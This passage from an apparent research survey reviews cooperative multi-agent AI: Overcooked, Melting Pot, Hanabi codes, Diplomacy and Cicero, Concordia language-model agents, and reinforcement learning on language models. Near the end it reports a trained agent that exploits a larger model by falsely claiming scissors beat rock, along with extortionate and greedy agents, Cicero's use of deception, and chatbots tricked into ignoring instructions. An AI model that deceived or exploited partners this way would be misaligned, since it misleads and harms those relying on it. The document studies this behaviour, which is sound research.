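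But agents trained in varied surroundings can still form private conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a task in which two agents must meet at one of two places. With unfamiliar partners and new meeting places, agents trained by Jha and colleagues' method earned about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and surroundings. The combined method also trains an agent to predict what the game will look like a moment later, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner. In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, this agent, again trained without human data, scored highest of the six tested.

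Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use *Overcooked* to study cooperation with strangers, so researchers have had many chances to fit their methods to this one game. *Overcooked V2*, a harder version, hides some information from the players, and in some kitchens they have to establish a convention during the game. In one such kitchen, self-play agents scored 145 with their training partner and −81 with a separately trained one. Agents trained with Other-Play, which hides arbitrary labels such as a lever's number, scored 121 and −3.

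Programs written by language models did far better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a model the rules of the game and up to two hours to write a program that would play well with a stranger's program. The model could test its program only against itself, and it took no part in the games that followed. In the same kitchen, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 with themselves and 172 with programs it had written in separate sessions. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together.

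GPT-6 Astra's programs beat every earlier method in all six of the benchmark's kitchens, but the model couldn't name any of the kitchens, so memorised solutions probably don't explain the results. All these models did learn from vast amounts of human writing, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that this shared knowledge may help the programs coordinate. People also rely on shared knowledge when they work with strangers.

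### Melting Pot

The cooks in *Overcooked* share a reward, but in a mixed-motive game a stranger may also try to take advantage. Du and colleagues point out that an agent then has to cooperate with willing partners while resisting exploitation by others. DeepMind built Melting Pot to test this. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) compare the problem to building a fleet of self-driving cars. The manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will mostly meet human drivers and rival makes or mostly one another, but they need to drive well in either case.

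Researchers first train a group of agents, the focal population, in a game. For the test, they combine some of these agents with a background population, which the focal agents have never met. A game together with a particular background population is called a scenario, and nobody may train agents in it. If m of the players are focal, their score is

score = (1/m) × (sum of the focal players' rewards)

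In some scenarios most players are focal, which tests whether a group's cooperation survives a few newcomers. In others, a few focal agents join a larger group and must learn its conventions. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent to see what happens when everyone behaves the same way.

The background players are also trained agents. The designers gave them special rewards and sometimes linked them with a few lines of code. In Cleanup, for example, one of them cleans the river only when others do. Training them took much less work than designing a new game for each test. The first version had 21 games and about 85 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) has more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

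Leibo and colleagues used three learning methods to train selfish agents and, except in games of pure conflict, prosocial agents, which shared all their rewards. With two of the methods, prosocial agents in versions of the concert game and the stag hunt did as well as selfish ones in training but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had only met cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Prosocial agents also did worse on average than selfish ones across the suite. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random, because selfish agents never learned to clean. Agents therefore need to be generous or guarded depending on whom they meet, which neither kind of training taught them.

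Background players usually earned more when they met prosocial agents, but the main score leaves out those players' rewards, so generosity to strangers counts as a weakness. A low score also doesn't always mean that agents had trouble with strangers. In the suite's cooking games, no agent did better than random even with its training partners.

Some groups depended on a fixed division of labour. In a game about running two chemical cycles, agents trained with one method did well together, but some had learned only part of the job. When copies of a single agent filled every place, the score was low. A mixed group of specialists can be efficient, but it is fragile if nobody can take over a missing role.

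A public contest in 2023 to train agents for Melting Pot attracted more than 100 teams, and several beat the existing baselines, according to the organisers, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*. A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (2025), casts doubt on what the scores measured. The top entries tended to do well in scenarios that required little cooperative ability, some lower-scoring entries appeared more cooperative, and the winner reportedly used hand-written rules tailored to particular games. The contest's successor in 2024 tested language-model agents in unfamiliar situations, as described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025).

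### Signals that outsiders couldn't read

Carroll and colleagues mention two agents that had trained together at Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards. The agents used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention no person would guess.

Training on reward alone should be expected to produce private codes of this kind. As in the lever game, any choice works as long as both partners make it, but here they have to agree on a whole vocabulary.

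The codes can also differ from human language in structure. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained one agent to ask another about objects that differed in colour, shape and style. With a large enough vocabulary, the answering agent could use a separate symbol for each object, so no symbol meant "blue" or "square". The agents had no reason to develop words for properties until the researchers cut the vocabulary and took away the answering agent's memory. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found that agents used their longest messages for the most common inputs, whereas people tend to use short words for common things. Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker wasn't penalised for sending them. When the researchers added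 a penalty for length, the agents' messages became more like human words in this respect.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents on human negotiations over books, hats and balls, then used reinforcement learning to get them better deals. When both agents kept learning, their messages drifted away from English, even though they had started with it. The researchers therefore let only one agent learn and froze the other after its training on human dialogue, so the learner still had to be understood by a partner that used ordinary English.

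Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) studied this drift in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One agent translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and both were rewarded for the quality of the German. The English could become very poor as long as the second agent could still use it. Rewarding likely English sentences preserved the grammar, but words could still change meaning. The best results came from also requiring the English to match a picture of what it described.

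In Hanabi, agents can largely agree with one another without agreeing with people. Chirra and colleagues tested several methods with three kinds of partner: a separately trained copy, bots trained on a large collection of human games, and a bot that follows conventions written by a community of players. The maximum score is 25.

| Method | Separately trained copy | Bots trained on human games | Bot using players' conventions |
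|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more random exploration | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions in writing | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by a GPT-6 Astra program that was given the conventions | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

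More random exploration almost solved the problem of play between separately trained copies, but it made play with the human-trained bots slightly worse. Agents trained with off-belief learning played much better with those bots. This method trains agents to interpret a partner's moves as if they came from a fixed reference policy, so the agents don't develop private codes. But no agent trained with the first three methods could work out the written conventions. The last method rewards a self-play agent for choosing the same moves as a program that follows the conventions, so the agent learns from both long practice and human knowledge. None of these tests included live human players.

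### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They write down their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. An army usually needs another army's support to take a defended territory. Players can support each other's armies, so they form alliances, which they are free to break. In the no-press version, players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

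In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human data. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least a certain average result against any opponent, including one that learned different habits.

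The guarantee does not hold with seven players. Whether a move works can depend on whether a neighbour supports it, and different groups can settle on different expectations about who supports whom. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA from scratch on the full seven-player game. They tested it with programs trained on human games, not with people, and found its style of play incompatible with theirs. They took this as evidence that the game has several equilibria and that self-play alone might never find the one people use.

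The next step was to let an agent improve on human play without moving too far from it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They first trained a network to imitate people. If τ(a) is the probability it gives to action a, the agent looks for a policy π that maximises

expected value − λ × D_KL(π ‖ τ)

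The second term is a penalty for differing from human play, and λ sets its size. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best choice is to play each action with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the action's expected value. Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, but B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the agent plays B about 23 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.02, it plays B about 94 per cent of the time. The agent therefore departs from human habits only when it gains enough by doing so, and it expects the other players to do the same. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of this agent, Diplodocus, had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

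In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, which added conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes the system. Cicero first predicts what each player will do, based on the board and the conversation so far. A planning program then improves these predictions using the penalty above and chooses moves for Cicero, along with desired moves for its partner. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 online games writes a message to fit these moves. Other programs discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would give away too much.

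Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, about twice its opponents' 12.4 per cent, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. People usually win this game by negotiating, but better tactics can also win it, and the score doesn't separate the effects of the two.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate Cicero's skill at strategy from its skill at communication. They ran two dozen games between people and Cicero and compared what the players said with what they did. Cicero consistently outplayed people, mainly through strategy, but it was limited at persuasion and deception. It had learned from human data to play in a way that worked among people and to write messages they could understand, but it was not as good at building alliances as its win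 rate suggested.

Human data matters most when a game has many equally good solutions and people have already settled on one. In *Overcooked*, the rules determine much of what a good partner does, and an agent can learn most of the rest by training with varied partners in varied kitchens. But agents can't learn from more self-play what a Hanabi player means by a hint, what an English word refers to or whom a Diplomacy player expects to support an attack. They need to get that knowledge from people, through recorded games, written conventions or the text used to train language models.

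## The case for language-model agents

A language model learns from a huge record of how people bargain, promise, complain and apologise before any experiment begins. Several of the DeepMind researchers behind Melting Pot, including Joel Leibo, who was also first author on the Gathering and Wolfpack study, came to see this as a better starting point than random behaviour. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced Concordia, a library for simulating groups of language-model agents, in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. They called such agents the next in a line of "model animals" for studying social dilemmas, after the rational chooser of economics and the reinforcement learner, which they nicknamed "Homo-RLicus".

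### Reasons for the move

Language-model agents can understand each other from the start because they already use phrases such as "half" and "by Friday" to mean the same things. Agents that learned to communicate from reward alone developed private codes, and some that started with English drifted away from it. Language-model agents can also roughly predict how people act as buyers, neighbours or judges, which helps them predict each other.

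Language models have also learned many human norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cleaning robot, an example from a 2016 paper on AI safety. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray phones aside, because somebody may want them back. A designer who trains the robot by reward needs a formula that covers phones, wrappers and everything else people leave lying around. A language model has already learned that phones are more likely to have owners, so its user can simply tell it to behave like a human janitor. The model can still go wrong, but typically by departing from its role, as chatbots do when users trick them into ignoring their instructions.

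Because the agents use language, researchers can study rules that are hard to build into a grid world. In Harvest, a fine took the form of a beam that deducted 50 points. In a text simulation, agents can propose a quota, argue about it and accuse each other of breaking it. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggested re-creating gold-rush California and medieval Iceland, which Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast had used to argue that legal order can arise without central enforcement. Researchers could then change the number of people and see whether the argument still holds.

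People can take part in text games by typing. Edward Hughes, first author of the Cleanup and Harvest study, recalled in an early 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, that it had been hard to get people into grid-world games, because they had to be good with a game controller and the researchers had to make sure that people and agents could see the same things. In a text game, a person can just type that they would like to donate $12. The *Overcooked* studies did recruit dozens of people to play in grid worlds, but typing is easier and also lets people negotiate. In the *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026*, a contest in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, people can enter as players through a web page.

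The experiments are also cheap to start. Hughes and Aron Vallinder had just published one in which language models decided how much to donate to each other. According to Hughes, a newcomer could run it in an online notebook with some credit for querying the models. The agents in Gathering, by comparison, trained for 40 million steps. But someone still paid to train the language model, and researchers who rent it can't change one part of that training and repeat it, so they give up much of the control that made training from scratch attractive.

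Finally, Hughes expected people to build real agents in the same way, by writing prompts such as a request for a restaurant table at seven. An agent that only tries to please its user might book every restaurant within three blocks and later cancel all but one. If everyone's agent did that, nobody could get a table. Hughes doubted that a general instruction to cooperate would help, because cooperative behavior depends on the situation. For example, drivers should normally stop at a red light, but not if creeping past it would prevent an accident behind them. Agents therefore need to work out how to cooperate in each situation, and experiments with language models test this ability in the kind of agent people will use.

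### How Concordia works

Concordia builds on the "generative agents" that Joon Sung Park and others introduced in 2023. These are simulated characters whose behaviour comes from a language model and a record of their own past. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a full record of a character's experiences would soon exceed that limit. Park's agents therefore keep their experiences in an associative memory, and a program retrieves the entries relevant to the current question. In the simulation, news spread between characters although nobody had programmed it to.

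A Concordia agent receives its observations as English sentences and stores them in a memory of this kind. A set of components then turns the memory into a short description of the agent's circumstances. One component might cover the agent's plans, another its money and a third its hunger. Most of them search the memory and have the language model summarise the results, but a component can also run ordinary code, for instance to count the calories an agent has eaten. The program joins the components' sentences into a prompt that asks what the agent will do next, and the model's answer is the action. In symbols,

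new text of component i ~ p( · | fⁱ(z, m))

action ~ p( · | f(z))

Here p is the language model, m is the memory and z is the current text of all the components. The functions f and fⁱ arrange this text into prompts. The sign ~ means the program draws the answer from the model's probabilities, so the same agent may act differently in a repeat of the experiment.

Experimenters can choose any components. The basic design follows the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who proposed that people generally act as though they were answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? Vezhnevets and colleagues hypothesize that a language model can answer these questions realistically if it is given enough information about the agent's history.

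An agent only describes what it is trying to do. Another program, the game master, determines what happens. The name comes from the storyteller in tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons. Like the agents, the game master has a memory, components and a language model. It repeatedly answers four questions of its own:

- What is the state of the world?
- What event results from the agents' actions?
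- What do the agents observe of it?
- How does the event change the grounded variables?

A grounded variable is a quantity, such as money or votes, that the experimenter wants to track exactly. If an agent tries to spend more money than it has, the game master can reject the action. The game master can also use ordinary code, so fish can breed at a rate set by a biologist's formula rather than one estimated by the language model.

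### One turn in a lobster fishery

Vezhnevets and colleagues mention a community that manages a lobster fishery as a possible experiment. Suppose that five people fish the same bay and have agreed to land at most 40 lobsters a day each. The game master tracks the number of lobsters and everyone's money. On this turn, an agent called Marta chooses what to do.

Marta observes that the bay now holds 600 lobsters, down from 700 last week, and that Tom landed 90 yesterday. Both observations go into her memory, and her components update their text. Her situation component now contains "One of the fishers has broken the limit." Her identity component contains "Marta helped to negotiate the limit, and the others respect her." Her finances component contains "She has $300 and must repay $500 on Friday." The program combines these sentences with the question of what Marta does next and sends them to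 the model. In the model's output, she lands 40 lobsters and tells Tom in front of the others that he broke the agreement.

The game master checks that this is possible and writes a statement of what happened. At $10 a lobster, Marta's money rises from $300 to $700, and the stock falls to 560. Tom and the two fishers on the quay receive an observation of the rebuke. The fifth fisher, who stayed at home, receives nothing. On Tom's turn, the rebuke is in his memory, and he may apologise, argue or keep taking 90.

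In Harvest, an envious agent fined those who picked too much because the fine reduced a penalty in its own reward. Marta has no reward to increase. She rebukes Tom because the model predicts that such a person would likely do so, and if Tom changes his behaviour, he does so through in-context learning. But a different description, for instance one that emphasized her debt, might have led her to land 90 lobsters too. The experimenter's choice of words can therefore matter as much as the weights for guilt and envy did in Harvest. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend repeating an experiment with varied details and wording, and they consider it an open question when such results apply to real people.

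Later versions made the game master more flexible. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) describes a redesign that lets experimenters set up the game master to enforce strict test rules or to guide a story. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses it to run simulated laboratory experiments as a series of scenes, each with a fixed place, cast and events.

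### Appropriateness instead of reward

March and Olsen distinguished two ways of justifying a decision. Under a logic of consequence, people compare the likely results of their options and choose the best. Under a logic of appropriateness, they do what someone in their position does in such a situation. Reinforcement learning and game theory use the logic of consequence, while Concordia's agents use the logic of appropriateness. These agents can still pursue a goal if their situation or role calls for one, and they may look like rational calculators if prompted to play economists. But the goal is part of their description, and the program has no number that measures how well they are doing.

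Leibo and colleagues (2024) built a theory of norms on this idea. In their theory, people follow conventions because of precedent, and even a remark can be a sanction. A behaviour is a norm if a convention of sanctioning encourages it and that convention holds among strangers, not just within a family or a group of friends. On this account, drivers honk at someone on the hard shoulder because that is what drivers do. This convention of honking supports the norm of staying off the shoulder.

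Punishing others usually makes the punisher worse off, so researchers in the earlier experiments had to give agents an incentive to do it, such as the 15 points they earned for hitting a marked agent in the taboo experiment. If people sanction others out of precedent, no such incentive is necessary. But this leaves the question of how the precedent began, which researchers who train agents from scratch hope to answer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, concede that their approach explains less about the origins of culture. They consider this worthwhile because starting with people who already have a culture lets them simulate much richer social behaviour.

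The theory also distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they can't. Most people know how close to stand to someone in conversation but couldn't put the rule into words. In a language-model agent, an explicit norm can be a sentence in the prompt, which a researcher can edit. An implicit norm lies in the model's weights, and changing it usually requires further training.

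The 2026 paper compares this theory with rational-choice theories, in which people maximise some measure of reward. It puts several of the group's own earlier studies in this category, including the inequity-averse agents and the berry-planting game. In a rational-choice model, the modeller has to reduce a complicated social situation to a few payoffs, and small changes in how those payoffs are ranked can completely change the result. The modeller must also decide beforehand what the agents want. In the newer theory, an agent's tastes can come from its culture and change through experience.

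Leibo and colleagues accept that people respond to incentives, but claim that their theory can explain everything that rewards explain, and more simply. This makes the theory hard to test, because it can explain opposite results. If fishers catch less after a fine goes up, they can be described as doing what people do when fines go up, and if they ignore the fine, as following some other pattern. An experiment can test whether a particular model and prompt predict what people do, but a failure would be evidence against that model or prompt more than against the theory.

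Whether the theory is simpler depends on how one counts assumptions. Vezhnevets and colleagues, like researchers who train agents from scratch, want to build in as little as possible, and they advise making "the minimal number of maximally general modeling choices". Using a language model is a single choice, but it builds in a large part of human culture.

### The return of reinforcement learning

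The case for language models also rests on a claim about how AI developed. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most powerful systems had all learned to imitate human language and "did not emerge from processes of rational calculation or reinforcement learning". They argued that reinforcement learning had seemed likely to produce agents with alien goals and a poor understanding of what people wanted. They said research should now study the systems that existed.

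This claim was already only partly true. For some years, companies had used reinforcement learning in the last stage of training their chatbots, with rewards from a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 then learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The method is now a standard part of training the strongest models. But these models learned from human text first, and reinforcement learning then built on what they had learned, instead of starting from random behaviour. The claim is therefore right only about reinforcement learning from scratch.

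The argument about shared knowledge still holds after this correction, because training a model to solve mathematics problems doesn't erase its knowledge that phones have owners. The correction poses a bigger problem for the argument about appropriateness. Training that rewards a model for reaching the right result favours a logic of consequence, which the model may also apply when it deals with others. In a September 2025 talk, summarised in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI*, Zhijing Jin reported that models optimised for reasoning often sustained cooperation less well than ordinary ones. This is consistent with the concern, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, because such models can differ in other ways too.

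Leibo and Vezhnevets don't expect language models to become cooperative just by growing more capable. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, criticises the usual sequence of training on fixed text, then on a fixed reward model, then testing on fixed benchmarks. None of these reacts to the system, whereas people, institutions and other AI systems do. In the paper's version of the restaurant problem, booking agents make phantom reservations, restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though each agent does its own task perfectly. The paper proposes developing and testing AI systems among others that adapt to them, which is close to what experimenters had been doing with reinforcement learners.

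### How far the field moved

The clearest sign of the shift is a change in the field's contests. The 2023 Melting Pot contest was about reinforcement learning, but Trivedi, Khan and colleagues announced in their report on it that its successor would use language-model agents and Concordia. Many of the same people organised both contests. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, written by the organisers of the 2024 contest, says that language models' growing ability to deal with people had shifted the field's interest away from reinforcement learning from scratch. The organisers were also trying to bring the shift about, since the contest's main goal, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models.

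Participation fell from more than 600 people in 2023 to 197 in the new contest in 2024, although entrants no longer had to train anything. The final evaluation in 2023 included 23 teams, and 25 teams submitted agents in 2024. Each team in 2024 wrote code around the same small language model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so nobody could win by paying for a better one. The agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to strike, agreed on a pub, negotiated an alliance between two villages and played games such as the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show.

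The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in situations that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. So training on text that must have contained many examples of human conventions didn't ensure that agents would follow them. The organisers had chosen Gemma 2 partly for its low cost and blamed some of the failures on the model itself, so the scores are weak evidence of what stronger models can do.

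The shift is less clear in the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminars. In February 2022, according to the foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Leibo proposed using Melting Pot to work out which abilities underlie human cooperation and then building them into AI. That May, Wolfram Barfuss proposed combining reinforcement learning with the study of complex systems. Language models are mentioned in none of the seven titles on the foundation's list for 2022, two of the six for 2025, and none of the nine for 2026. Several of the 2026 titles concern AI agents, and two name reinforcement learning or one of its methods. One of those two talks was about learning from recorded games in mixed-motive settings, and the other was about training agents to be robust and varied. The list has no talks from 2023 or 2024, so it can't show when the change happened.

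The Cooperative AI Foundation's other activities also cover both reinforcement learning and language-model agents. It awarded €172,000 for a 2023–2025 project by Barfuss on when reinforcement learners come to cooperate without their designers intending it. In September 2026 it published a research agenda by Tewolde, one of its doctoral fellows, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. The agenda is about comparing mechanisms that could help language-model agents cooperate.

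Most of this evidence comes from a small circle around DeepMind and the foundation, so it shows more about what leading researchers promoted than about how many others followed them. The field's emphasis changed, but researchers outside the contests continued to train agents from scratch. Examples include Willis and colleagues' measurements of selfishness from 2025, and Lee and colleagues' tournament of opponent shapers and Zhang and colleagues' cooking agents, both from 2026.

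## The case for reinforcement learning on top of language models

A language model has learned a good deal about how people cooperate, but its developers usually train it alone. It writes an answer, a program or another network scores the answer, and the training includes no other agent whose interests conflict with the model's. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong when such systems interact. Many AI companies' crawlers, programs that collect training data from the web, visited small code-hosting sites at once and knocked some offline, although each was only collecting data as intended.

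Researchers who take the third position want to keep what a model learned from text and then train it by reward among other agents. The model would already have learned a language and what a promise is, so it would only have to learn how to treat its partners when something is at stake. How it learns to treat them would depend largely on whose reward the training uses.

### One reward for the whole team

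The simplest choice is to give all the agents the same reward. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this by extending group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Because the average serves as the expected score, GRPO doesn't need a second large network to estimate it.

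The multi-agent version, MAGRPO, compares joint attempts. Several models write their parts at the same time, the parts together form one attempt, and the system repeats this G times. The advantage of attempt g is

Aᵍ = Rᵍ − (R¹ + R² + … + Rᴳ)/G

where R is the joint reward. If four attempts by two models score 2, 3, 3 and 4, the average is 3. Training raises the probability of what both models wrote in the last attempt and lowers the probability of what both wrote in the first. After training, each model works from its own prompt.

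In one writing task, two models with 1.7 billion parameters each summarised the same Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail. After training, they earned 94.5 per cent of the possible reward, while a single untrained model with 4 billion parameters earned 36.7 per cent and took three times as long. But the reward measured only features such as the ratio of the two lengths, the overlap in vocabulary and the variety of linking words. The untrained model had little information about which features would be rewarded, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference in the quality of the summaries.

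The coding tasks are better evidence because tests can check whether a program works. One model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, and neither saw the other's work. The table gives the percentage of tests passed on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on a set Liu and colleagues compiled from problems that divide naturally into two parts.

| System | HumanEval | Divisible problems |
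|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| The same model after training on its own | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two untrained 3-billion-parameter models | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| The pair after MAGRPO | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| The pair after MAGRPO, with error messages and a second try | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Training taught the two models to fit their work together, and on suitable problems they beat a single larger model. When they did, the main function often called the helper, as the reward encouraged, but also contained a complete solution of its own in case the helper failed.

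Liu and colleagues defend the joint reward with an example. A team earns 10 if both agents choose the first of two actions, 7 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Suppose the designer splits the 10 equally but splits the 7 so that the agent that chose the second action gets 6 and the other gets 1. If both agents are choosing the first action, either can get 6 instead of 5 by switching to the second, so the team ends up with 7. With a joint reward, both agents aim for the outcome that earns the team 10.

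They write of a team of programmers that "None of these agents is self-interested". That is reasonable if one company runs the whole team, but purchasing programs that belong to two different companies have no joint reward to maximise. One response is to change the payoffs. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a framework in which language models contribute to a public good in turn, and carefully tuned rewards make universal cooperation an equilibrium, though someone still needs the authority to set everyone's rewards.

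A second reply is that one owner may be able to influence agents that belong to others. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate a teacher model's cooperative reasoning and persuasive dialogue, then placed it among four unmodified teammates. Cooperation rose from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent through conversation alone. However, the training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The method also relies on teammates that are easy to persuade, and an agent with worse aims might persuade them too.

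### When each agent keeps its own reward

Piche and colleagues tested what happens when two language-model agents each learn from their own reward in three games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They removed its name and called the moves A and B so that a model couldn't simply recall advice about the game.

In each round of Trust-and-Split, the most revealing game, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. They exchange one message each and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. If both demand all ten, they get five each, worth 55 in total, or 27.5 per player on average. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the player who values them more, the total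 is 100, and each player averages 50 over many rounds because the winning hand changes sides.

With ordinary multi-agent GRPO, models from several families all became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out earning more than the mutual-defection payoff, then fell back to it. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other their hands honestly but still demanded all the coins.

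Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used a much smaller model and a different learning method, and also found that two agents learning independently in the prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection. So the model's knowledge of human cooperation did not prevent a problem that independent learners have had since the 1990s. They then let one agent learn only after its partner had updated several times, as in earlier work on opponent shaping. This agent learned to exploit its partner in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting together, it led its partner to cooperate.

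Adding the two rewards together fixes the greed but creates a new weakness. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for agents built on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| What the agent learned from | With an agent of its own kind | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
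| Its own reward, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on a joint reward are excellent partners for each other and easy prey for anybody else. Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that is cheap enough for large models, aims at reciprocity instead. An action's advantage is how much better than expected a player does after it. Ignoring the discounting of older rounds, training changes the probability of agent A's action in proportion to

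A's advantage + β × B's advantage × (sum of A's earlier advantages)

Suppose β is 1, and a generous action leaves A 0.5 worse off than expected and B 1 better off. If A's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and A becomes more generous. If they add up to −2, the total is −2.5, and A becomes less generous. A therefore learns to help B when earlier play has gone well for A, and to stop when it hasn't.

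An owner would have reason to choose such an agent. Compared with a greedy agent, it loses 1.3 points against a greedy opponent but gains 14.1 with a partner like itself. It is also hard to exploit. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against a fixed copy of it, the new agent learned to cooperate. They also trained a new agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model that OpenAI released in 2025, set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, this agent began to exploit the larger model. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins.

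Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages only during training. A company can meet this condition by training copies of its own agent together and then releasing one. Reliability is a bigger problem. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and when the researchers applied the same settings to a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

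### Working out who the partner is

Weis and colleagues argue that agents can learn to cooperate through ordinary reinforcement learning, without a special term in the update, if they can adapt within a game and meet a wide enough variety of partners.

Like language models, their agents are sequence models, networks that read a series of events and predict what comes next. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2. Each player therefore gets 1 point in a round when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. Each agent sees everything in the game so far.

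Each learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, like the policies in the main LOLA experiment. Nobody tells the agent which kind of partner it has, so it must infer this from the partner's moves, which the paper calls in-context co-player inference.

An agent first trained only against fixed strategies learned to recognise a strategy during the game and switch to the best reply. Its weights didn't change while it played, so this was in-context learning. But it looked to its partner much like a naive learner, because it changed its behaviour in whatever direction increased its reward.

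That makes it open to extortion. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to draw cooperation from the frozen one while giving less in return, which would have been impossible if the frozen agent had always defected. The new agent earned about 0.9 or 1.25 points a round, depending on the learning method.

Next, the researchers trained two extortioners against each other. As in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, the two moved towards full cooperation. Here the change began within a game, as each agent adapted to the other's pressure, and the updates between games reinforced it.

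In the mixed pool, the fixed strategies keep the agents adapting, because an agent that stopped would do badly in half its games. While the agents adapt, other learners can put pressure on them, and mutual pressure leads to cooperation. The same agent acts as a naive learner within a game and as a shaper across games, whereas Meulemans and colleagues had needed separate agents for these two roles.

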